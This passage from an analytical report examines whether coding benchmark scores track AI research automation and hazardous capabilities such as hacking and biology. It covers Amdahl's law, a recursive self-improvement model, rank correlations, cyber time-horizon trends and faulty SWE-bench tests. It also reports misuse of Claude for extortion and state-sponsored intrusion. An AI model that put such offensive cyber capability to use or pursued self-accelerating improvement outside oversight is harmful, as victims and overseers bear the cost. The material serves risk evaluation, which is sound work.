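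RE-Bench, which METR released later in 2024, has seven problems that are closer to the work of an AI company, such as making a training program run faster. METR also had human experts attempt them under time limits. The agents tried things quickly, and with two hours per problem the best of them scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts made better use of extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored about twice as high as the best agents with 32 hours in total.

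In *PaperBench* (2025), another OpenAI benchmark, the agent reproduces the results of a published machine learning paper without the original code. The papers' authors helped write the scoring rules, which break each paper into a tree of small requirements. A language model marks each requirement as met or not met, and a weighted sum gives the score. The best agent in the original tests scored 21%. According to *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), the agents improved little after the first hour. A cheaper version called Code-Dev checks only whether the agent wrote the right code, without running it. An agent could score well on Code-Dev even if its experiments would crash or produce different results from the paper's.

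All three benchmarks test implementation, and the full versions also test running experiments, though on a much smaller scale than at a leading company. MLE-bench and RE-Bench give the agent some freedom to design its approach. In all three, people chose the question and decided in advance what would count as success.

Models have improved greatly at this kind of task since then. On CORE-Bench, where an agent must rerun a published study's analysis using the study's code and data, the best score rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent results from developers' own reports, in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems but still fail most complex debugging problems.

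Scores on SWE-bench rose to near the maximum over roughly the same period. This is weak evidence that software engineering scores predict research engineering scores, because almost every ability of language models improved in those years. A better test would be whether, among models of about the same age, those with higher software engineering scores also had higher research engineering scores. One reason for caution is that in 2024, GPT-4o did very well on OpenAI's interview questions but failed every trial on METR's machine learning tasks. However, the interview questions are short, and a test on large repositories might have predicted its failure.

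### Reports from inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence that programming skill carries over into research comes from the companies that build the models. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

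The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speedup for real training. The comparison between models on the same program is more informative, and shows that Mythos Preview is far better at one kind of research engineering than a skilled person given a day. The work consists of changing the code, measuring the time and trying again, as a software engineer does to speed up a slow website.

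Anthropic also tried agents on the less tightly specified problem of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. The resulting method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

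In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The company used its own models to rate internal messages and documents on Epoch AI's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" is level 4 on the scale, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning Claude did at least large parts of it under close direction, and none was at level 5.

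A share of 26% doesn't mean that people do 26% less work, because they still supervise the tasks Claude leads, and some of those may be tasks nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Work like this can raise Claude's share without reducing researchers' work. The index is still good evidence of a rapid change in how the company works, even though the company graded itself.

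Anthropic's evidence about judgement is weaker. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another model, which was shown how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's answer 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025.

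The researchers had gone wrong in every one of these cases, so it was fairly easy to suggest something better. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Models may therefore be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes, but an agent working alone also has to recognise when the current plan is good.

### Two papers that agents couldn't write

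Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the whole process. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from what it has handled before. Because the papers were unpublished, an agent couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote them had spent months on the same questions and could judge its work in detail.

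Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credits for graphics processors and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors graded the results from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed almost every technical problem without help, including a missing system directory that kept crashing four rented machines. The only fault the researchers had to fix was in the scaffold. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

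The agents' first ideas were also sensible and similar to the authors' own, but the agents made mistakes in testing them. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tables tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets, and never changed direction afterwards.

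Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so more money wouldn't have helped. Each could also send drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later considered most serious. But it listed those faults beside many minor ones, and the two agents responded by adding caveats instead of running a better experiment. One draft relied on a few writing styles that the agent had picked by hand. A researcher who was told of this flaw would probably have collected new data.

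Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model or scaffold. Stronger models were already available or soon would be, and the researchers plan to test them.

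These rejections seem to conflict with the agents' success at supervising a stronger model, which was also an open research problem. The most likely explanation is that the agents in Anthropic's experiment could check every idea against a score that measured what the researchers wanted, so they could quickly tell good ideas from bad ones. No such score exists for whether a paper answers its question, so the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to judge that for themselves, and they did it badly.

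The importance of this weakness depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says its models already do well. If so, a developer could make a great deal of progress with agents that couldn't write an acceptable paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Even incremental work requires someone to choose what to measure, and if a team optimises the wrong metric, working faster will make its model worse sooner.

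### How often researchers step in

OpenAI's records of its own researchers fall between these two. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claims to have built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents at the company were working 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of a person in its research organisation.

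However, in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This figure counts a brief correction the same as an afternoon of help, so it doesn't measure how much of the researchers' time the agents saved. It also excludes failed tasks. Still, agents usually had human help when they succeeded at these long tasks, whereas SWE-bench and MLE-bench don't allow any.

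OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of tasks. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, technical help and monitoring of training runs notably so, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Several teams saw attendance fall at their office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers seem to have handed over the engineering first and kept most of the decisions. They may prefer to make those decisions themselves, so the records don't prove that agents would make them badly.

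### Why research speeds up less than coding

Even an agent that programs perfectly can speed up only the parts of a project that consist of programming. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, those 40 days shrink to 4, while the other 60 stay the same. The project now takes 64 days, a speedup of about 1.56 times. If coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days, a speedup of about 1.67 times.

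Making coding ten times faster again would save even less time. It would cut coding from 4 days to 0.4 and reduce the remaining time by under 6%. Halving the 30 days of waiting for experiments would save 15 days, about four times as much as eliminating the rest of the coding. Once agents have made programming fast, coding scores can keep rising while research hardly speeds up. Code review is already one bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

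Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs the same amount of code as before, but Anthropic's own figures suggest otherwise. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. If each project still needed a fixed amount, code output could grow only as fast as the number of finished projects, and for researchers who used to spend half their time coding, even instant coding would at most double that number. Either researchers are using the extra code for something else, perhaps to try ideas they would once have argued about, or the code has become longer without doing more.

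Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase implies. He used a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output is

(code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI. With β at one half and the amount of other work unchanged, 8 times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research. The answer changes little if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for one another than the formula assumes. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if agents mainly speed up less important code. If AI-written code is also nearly twice as wordy, as an early trial hinted, it falls to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

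Staff surveys give higher numbers but are less reliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wants larger samples and more detailed answer options. In trials, ordinary programmers have also misjudged how much AI speeds them up.

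The pace of research at the whole company had risen less. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that AI was nowhere near producing a lasting doubling of the company's overall rate of progress, and that the gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Researchers could still each be producing 2.8 times as much, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress equals the researchers' speedup, raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power, raised to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a researcher speedup of 2.8 makes progress only about 1.8 times faster. Doubling the pace would take a speedup of about 3.5.

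Anthropic hasn't published how it reached its conclusion, so nobody outside the company can check it. The finding also dates from April, and the share of work that Claude leads may have risen a good deal by August.

### The limit set by computing power

Agents can write the code for ten experiments in the time one used to take, but if the company has enough processors for only two, the other eight have to wait. Experiments use most of the computing power in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and the rest to the final training runs.

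How tight this limit is depends on whether research skill can substitute for computing. A better researcher may learn from one small experiment what a worse one learns from five large ones. Economists have tried to measure this trade-off from how companies divided their spending between staff and computing as prices changed, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive, or at least asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of either.

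In August, new security rules at OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, and within a week the number of processors running one type of training experiment on models of that class fell by 59%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses ready, which hints that processors were scarcer than code. The company also reports that each experimenter now runs more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but its computing power grew over the same period, so the increase can't be due to agents alone.

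Software engineering skill can loosen the limit by making programs waste less. If a program uses only half of what a processor can do, better code can at most double the number of experiments. A similar limit applies to training as a whole. If a training run has two parts that cost the same, and agents make one of them 52 times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half because the other part costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in spurts, with agents quickly improving whatever is cheap to test and progress then slowing until they can improve the rest.

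The possibility that worries many researchers is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help even more. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
- how much research effort increases when models become more capable
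- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement causes a larger one. If it is below 1, the effect dies away.

They set the first quantity at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much faster engineers work to estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

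At 9%, the product is about 0.59. A 1% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to a further 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. So the loop already adds to progress but doesn't sustain itself. AI would keep improving anyway, because companies keep buying processors and hiring people.

The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because they cover different sizes of model and different parts of training. If the true rate is 10 and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing going to coding agents had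 grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% estimate is also based partly on engineers' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think the real value has been increasing. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such an acceleration could also be narrow. The loop only requires models that are good at improving algorithms, and a computer can score much of that work automatically. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where coding, mathematics and other easily checked skills advance very quickly while skills that depend on scarce data lag behind. Coding scores would then rise steeply, but a model's ability to judge a cell culture or deceive a bank's fraud team might improve no faster than before.

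## Whether coding scores rise with, or ahead of, hazard scores

Developers publish coding scores with nearly every new model. Hazard evaluations, which test an ability that bears directly on a specific kind of serious harm, take longer to build, so it would be convenient if rising coding scores gave early warning of danger. That hope could mean three different things, and each needs its own test:

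- **Rising together.** Models with higher coding scores also have higher hazard scores.
- **Adding information.** Coding scores predict hazard scores better than general ability and release date do by themselves.
- **Moving first.** Coding scores rise before hazard scores, which would make them a leading indicator.

If every model improved at everything each year, coding scores would rise with hacking scores, but they would also rise with poetry scores, and a model's release date would be just as useful a warning. If coding scores added information beyond the release date, they would help an evaluator choose which of two new models to examine first. They would give people time to prepare only if they rose before hacking scores did.

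### How closely benchmarks agree

A rank correlation compares the order in which two tests place the same models. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). It ignores the size of the gaps between models, which is useful when scores bunch up near a test's maximum. For n models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a coding test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a hacking test. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That looks strong, but with only five models, 8 of the 120 possible orders would give 0.8 or more by luck.

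Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks, with at least five models in common for each pair. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". There was no hazard category, so 0.68 is only a rough guide to how closely coding scores correlate with hacking or biology scores.

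Epoch AI warns that many of these correlations come from few models, and that those models aren't a random sample, because nobody runs every model on every test. It also warns that the range of release dates strongly affects the correlations. METR's time horizon results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

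### The effect of release dates

A simple calculation shows how misleading a wide range of dates can be. Suppose a model's coding score is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on its release date and one that is pure chance. Its hacking score has the same date part and a separate chance part. If the date part has a variance (a measure of spread) of 4 and each chance part has a variance of 1, the correlation between the two scores is

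4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

Coding scores would then easily pass a test of whether they rise with hazard scores. But they would add no information beyond a model's release date, because a model that programs unusually well for its date would be no more likely than others to hack well.

Halving the range of dates cuts the variance of the date part to 1, and the correlation falls to 0.5. Halving the range again lowers the correlation to 0.2, although the relationship between the two skills is the same in all three cases.

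Statisticians remove the effect of a third quantity, such as date, with a partial correlation:

r(coding, hacking | date) = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between coding and hacking, and r₂ and r₃ are the correlations of each with date. In the example with the wide range of dates, r₂ and r₃ are both about 0.894. Their product is 0.8, so the numerator is zero.

Epoch AI's figures allow a crude check of the same kind for general ability. The median correlation between a benchmark and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 0.90. Two benchmarks that each correlate at 0.90 with the index, and have nothing else in common, would correlate with each other at 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The actual medians, 0.73 overall and 0.79 within categories, are lower, so general ability could account for all of the correlation between a typical pair, though some pairs may also share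 something else. The check is crude because medians don't combine exactly, and because Epoch AI calculates the index from the same benchmarks, which makes the 0.90 too high.

### Looking beyond general ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what else the scores have in common. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

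The first weighted sum of benchmark scores captured about half of the variation, and the main benchmarks had similar weights in it. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had a weight of 0.30, and the coding test Aider polyglot had 0.29. Coding and science tests are therefore both good measures of general ability.

The second sum was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave the most weight to office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". No coding test had a large weight, so what remains after general ability looks more like skill at long practical tasks than skill at programming. A hazard that requires days of independent work might follow this pattern, but the analysis included no hazard evaluations. It also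 filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, which may overstate how closely the benchmarks correlate.

Two explanations fit such a strong general factor. One underlying ability may drive performance on every task, so a model that gets better at coding also gets better at hacking. Alternatively, developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all, and coding and hacking would stop improving together if a developer neglected one. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven strengths as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is correct, a past correlation between coding and hazard scores could disappear when a company changes what it trains for.

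Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, these use the same formula as the general index:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For the software index, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and finds the ability that best fits the model's software scores alone. A model with 160 on software and 155 overall does better on software tests than expected from its general ability.

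Most generations of Claude score higher on software engineering than on Epoch AI's general index, according to *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Checking whether such models also beat their general index on cybersecurity would directly test whether coding scores add information, but the article compares Claude's software index only with its mathematics and general ones. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of the cyber trend, which fits the idea that models good at programming are also good at hacking, but GPT-5.5 was ahead of the trend too. These results aren't enough to separate the effect of software skill from other changes in the models.

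Two features of the indices limit what this comparison can show. Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A sudden jump by one model will still show up, but if hacking had improved twice as fast as programming since 2023, the two lines would still rise at the same overall pace. The cyber index also includes some ordinary programming. In one of its tests, NL2Bash, models turn plain English into terminal commands, so part of any agreement between the cyber and software indices comes from this overlap.

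The general index combines 41 benchmarks by Epoch AI's count, including several coding tests, so subtracting general ability also subtracts some of the coding ability the comparison is meant to examine. A fairer comparison would use a general index that excludes coding tests.

### Differences within coding

Another difficulty is that coding scores may disagree with each other. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,800 code-completion tasks in six programming languages. Its six task categories were derived from records of more than a billion uses of code-completion tools by programmers. One category tests whether a model can use a specialised software library, and another tests whether it can infer a program's business rules from the surrounding code.

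Across the 54 combinations of model and language, the average rank correlation between categories was only 0.44. Between using libraries and inferring business rules, it was 0.16. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same overall (43.5% and 43.3%), but GPT-5.5 led by 19 points on completing complicated syntax, while DeepSeek led by 18 points on inferring business rules.

Chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Each category has only 50 tasks per language, so a score of 40% could easily be several points too high or too low, and this noise lowers correlations. Ranking the nine models by their averages across all six languages raises the correlation between using libraries and inferring rules from 0.16 to 0.38. The models are also fairly close in age, so they lack the shared time trend that raises correlations elsewhere. An evaluator who wants a warning would still have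 to decide which coding score to watch. A model that uses unfamiliar libraries well may be good at writing scripts for laboratory robots, but noticing that a payroll system lets the wrong people approve pay rises seems closer to inferring business rules.

Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a hazardous skill in *TOSSS*. They showed 14 models versions of the same function from before and after a security fix and asked which version they preferred, without mentioning security. On 500 pairs in C and C++, the scores ranged from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.88.

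The two models sold specifically for coding, Codestral 2508 and Qwen3 Coder Next, scored 0.68 and 0.64. Both were in the bottom four, as they were on 500 Java pairs. When Damie and colleagues explicitly asked for the more secure version, most models improved, but Codestral's score fell to 0.61.

This is weak evidence against using coding scores to predict hacking ability, because a model sold for coding doesn't necessarily have a high coding score. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both excellent at coding, scored about 0.87 and 0.86, and Codestral scored much higher than Mistral Large 2512, a bigger general model from the same company. Choosing the safer of two functions is also a defensive skill, and a model may have it without being able to write an exploit.

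By contrast, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that another coding model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, succeeded on 80% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, where agents exploit flaws in web applications. GPT-5, released that August, had scored 40%. But the two models differ in more than coding practice, so the comparison can't show that coding practice caused the gain.

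### How fast the horizons grow

Software and hacking skill can be compared by time horizon, the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR originally found that the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Sean Peters, a software engineer who funded the work himself, applied the same measure to hacking. He combined five sets of tasks, ranging from typing a single command to a competition problem that took the first successful team 25 hours. He tested models from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the hacking horizon doubled about every five months.

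Peters' project led to the founding of Lyptus Research, according to his grant page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Lyptus repeated the measurement in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI uses its own hacking tasks and requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%.

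| Tasks | Source and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's results since late 2024, calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Hacking | Peters, 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Hacking | Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Hacking | Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Hacking | AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
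| Hacking | AISI, estimate of February 2026, for the period since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Estimates of the doubling time for hacking skill differ more from one another than the best of them differ from METR's figure for software. Peters and Lyptus both start in 2019, but one doubling time is almost twice the other. AISI cut its estimate from 8 months to 4.7 in one winter. When AISI left out any one model, the February estimate moved to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes METR's 4.2. So there is no good evidence that either skill has been growing faster.

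The similar growth in the horizons is the best evidence that coding and hacking rise together, but it doesn't show that coding adds information. Peters suspects that larger models, better algorithms and longer reasoning drive both trends. His hacking tasks also overlap with programming, since 162 of the 552 came from NL2Bash, a set of ordinary terminal commands that is also in Epoch AI's cyber index.

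To find out whether coding scores add information, researchers need to compare models of about the same age, but time horizons are too noisy for that. In Peters' tests, the small model o4-mini scored slightly higher than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He found no grading error and attributed the result to chance, because each model had tried each task only once.

### Twelve hours on one scale, three on the other

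The software and hacking horizons differ much more in length than in growth rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks and about 3 hours on Lyptus' hacking tasks, both at a 50% success rate. If this fourfold gap is a lead time, hacking would reach 12 hours about 11 months after software did, which is two doublings at 5.7 months each. A government could then use today's software horizon to forecast next year's hacking horizon.

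But much of the gap may come from how many tokens each model could use. Lyptus allowed two million per task. When it gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million, that model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If Opus 4.6's hacking horizon grew by the same factor, it would be about 10 hours, and the apparent lead would shrink from 11 months to little more than one month. A larger budget might also lengthen the software horizon, which would widen the gap again. A fair comparison would run the same model on both sets of tasks with the same series of token budgets.

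The people who time the tasks affect the result just as directly. If one group takes an hour to solve a problem and another takes two, a model that solves it half the time has a one-hour horizon by the first group's times and a two-hour horizon by the second's. This mattered a great deal in Peters' study, where the best horizon was 6 minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software. His hardest tasks came from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams break into prepared programs to find a hidden piece of text. For some of these, he used the time at which the first team worldwide submitted the answer, and he estimated times for many of the other tasks by comparison with those. He agrees that using such fast solvers may explain much of the gap, because METR timed ordinary professionals.

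Contest times can also be too long, since a team may work on other problems first. Peters had little other evidence. He estimated most of the remaining times with an AI system's help, and relied on it more as the tasks got harder.

Peters' results don't agree well with Lyptus' either. If the 6-minute horizon of June 2025 had doubled every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Lyptus measured about three hours, ten times as much. Models can't have improved that much faster than the trend without other tests showing it, so most of the difference must come from the tasks, the timing and the limits on the models, such as Peters' maximum of 25 tool calls on his hardest tasks.

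Some of the gap between software and hacking may still be real. Peters suggests that hacking gives a model less useful feedback, and that one wrong step can ruin an exploit without any sign of what went wrong. But if Lyptus' experts were twice as fast as METR's programmers, correcting for that and for the token budget would put Opus 4.6 ahead on hacking, at about 20 hours. The data can't rule this out, so the gap in level can't support a forecast.

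A model with a short horizon can still do harm. In August 2025, two months after Peters' measurement, Anthropic reported that a person with little skill had used Claude to extort money from at least 17 organisations. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and could step in when the model got stuck, and a horizon doesn't measure what a model can do with that help.

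### Looking for a lead

If coding and hacking scores both rise steadily at the same rate, one can't tell from the trends which moves first, because shifting a straight line along the time axis looks the same as shifting it up or down. One can identify a lead only if the rate changes, for example if coding progress speeds up one month and hacking progress speeds up in a later month.

Both trends became about 1.7 times faster around 2024. The doubling time for software fell from about 7 months to 4.2, and Lyptus' figure for hacking fell from 9.8 months to 5.7. AISI connects its own faster trend with the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing suggests that the two trends sped up for the same reason and that neither led the other, although researchers chose the starting points of the faster trends in advance, and such data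 would not show a delay of a few months.

A second departure from trend came with Claude Mythos Preview, which made working exploits routine. On AISI's hacking tasks, it and GPT-5.5 both scored far above the earlier trend. Growth in the software time horizon had not sped up before the release, so anyone tracking it would have had no warning. The sign was faint even afterwards, since the doubling time falls only from 4.2 months to 4.0 when AISI adds Mythos Preview to METR's software results.

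Both measures were near their limits by then, which weakens the comparison. METR was running out of tasks long enough for the strongest models to fail. AISI had only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, even though AISI allowed just 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The true jumps in software and hacking may therefore have been larger than METR's and AISI's figures show.

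A more basic problem with results by release date is that a model's coding and hacking abilities come out on the same day, so the dates can't show which improved first. A developer could find out by running coding and hacking tests on versions of one model saved at many points during training, which would also prevent differences in release date or company from confusing the result. Such versions can differ a lot, as AISI found when it tested two versions of Mythos Preview, but AISI's and Epoch AI's comparisons of those two versions cover only security tests.

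The Lyptus study found that models anyone can download trailed closed models by about 5.7 months on the hacking tasks. This is the one usable lead in the study, and it doesn't involve coding scores. Closed models' current results on hacking tests are the best forecast of what downloadable models will soon be able to do to a computer network.

### Biology

The closest comparison for biology is *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. Its researchers estimated four abilities, or axes, for each AI model instead of one, and used the test scores to determine what the four were. Questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, fell on an axis with other science questions, while SWE-bench Pro fell on a separate axis with other long practical tasks. The version with four abilities predicted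 held-out scores much better than the version with one.

The separation is uncertain because the data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Scores on separate axes can rise together over time, so the separation doesn't contradict Epoch AI's strong general factor.

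On these estimates, coding scores did not rise ahead of hazard scores. Every model since 2023 was above the human groups on the science axis, but the best models did not reach the level of skilled generalists on the practical axis until about the summer of 2026. The best model score on WMDP biology was 0.875, compared with 0.605 for experts in the field. High scores on SWE-bench Pro would therefore have come about three years too late to warn of what models know about pathogens.

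These tests mostly measure how much a model can recall, though, and even experts do poorly on them because they cover so many specialties. For hands-on work, nobody has a trend to compare with coding. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues tested only models from mid-2025, and its result was too imprecise even for a good baseline. ABC-Bench can't show a trend either, because Claude Opus 4 already scored close to the maximum at writing robot scripts, so later models can't score much higher. Estimating a lead time for biology would require repeated trials with successive models, each large enough to detect a modest benefit.

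## How coding benchmarks misstate ability

A coding score can be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to programming ability, but comparisons between coding scores and hazard scores assume that both are accurate. If a coding score is too low, a developer may release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs. If it is too high, the developer may restrict a harmless model, or trust one with work that it will get wrong. OpenAI recognised this problem when it introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and wrote that its Preparedness work had to include checking the tests.

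### Correct answers that fail the tests

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems to find out whether the models or the benchmark was responsible. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

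OpenAI audited only problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, so that figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% were faulty, partly because project maintainers had accepted every original fix. But maintainers accept a fix because it works, and its tests may still reject other correct fixes.

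In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a new function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a patch that repairs the fault but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one human fix repaired three faults in a mathematics library, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

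Faults like these make scores too low, especially for the strongest models, which may fail few other problems. A weak model would fail many of the faulty problems anyway. Someone judging hazard from the scores could therefore underestimate what a strong model can do.

### Answers that models have already seen

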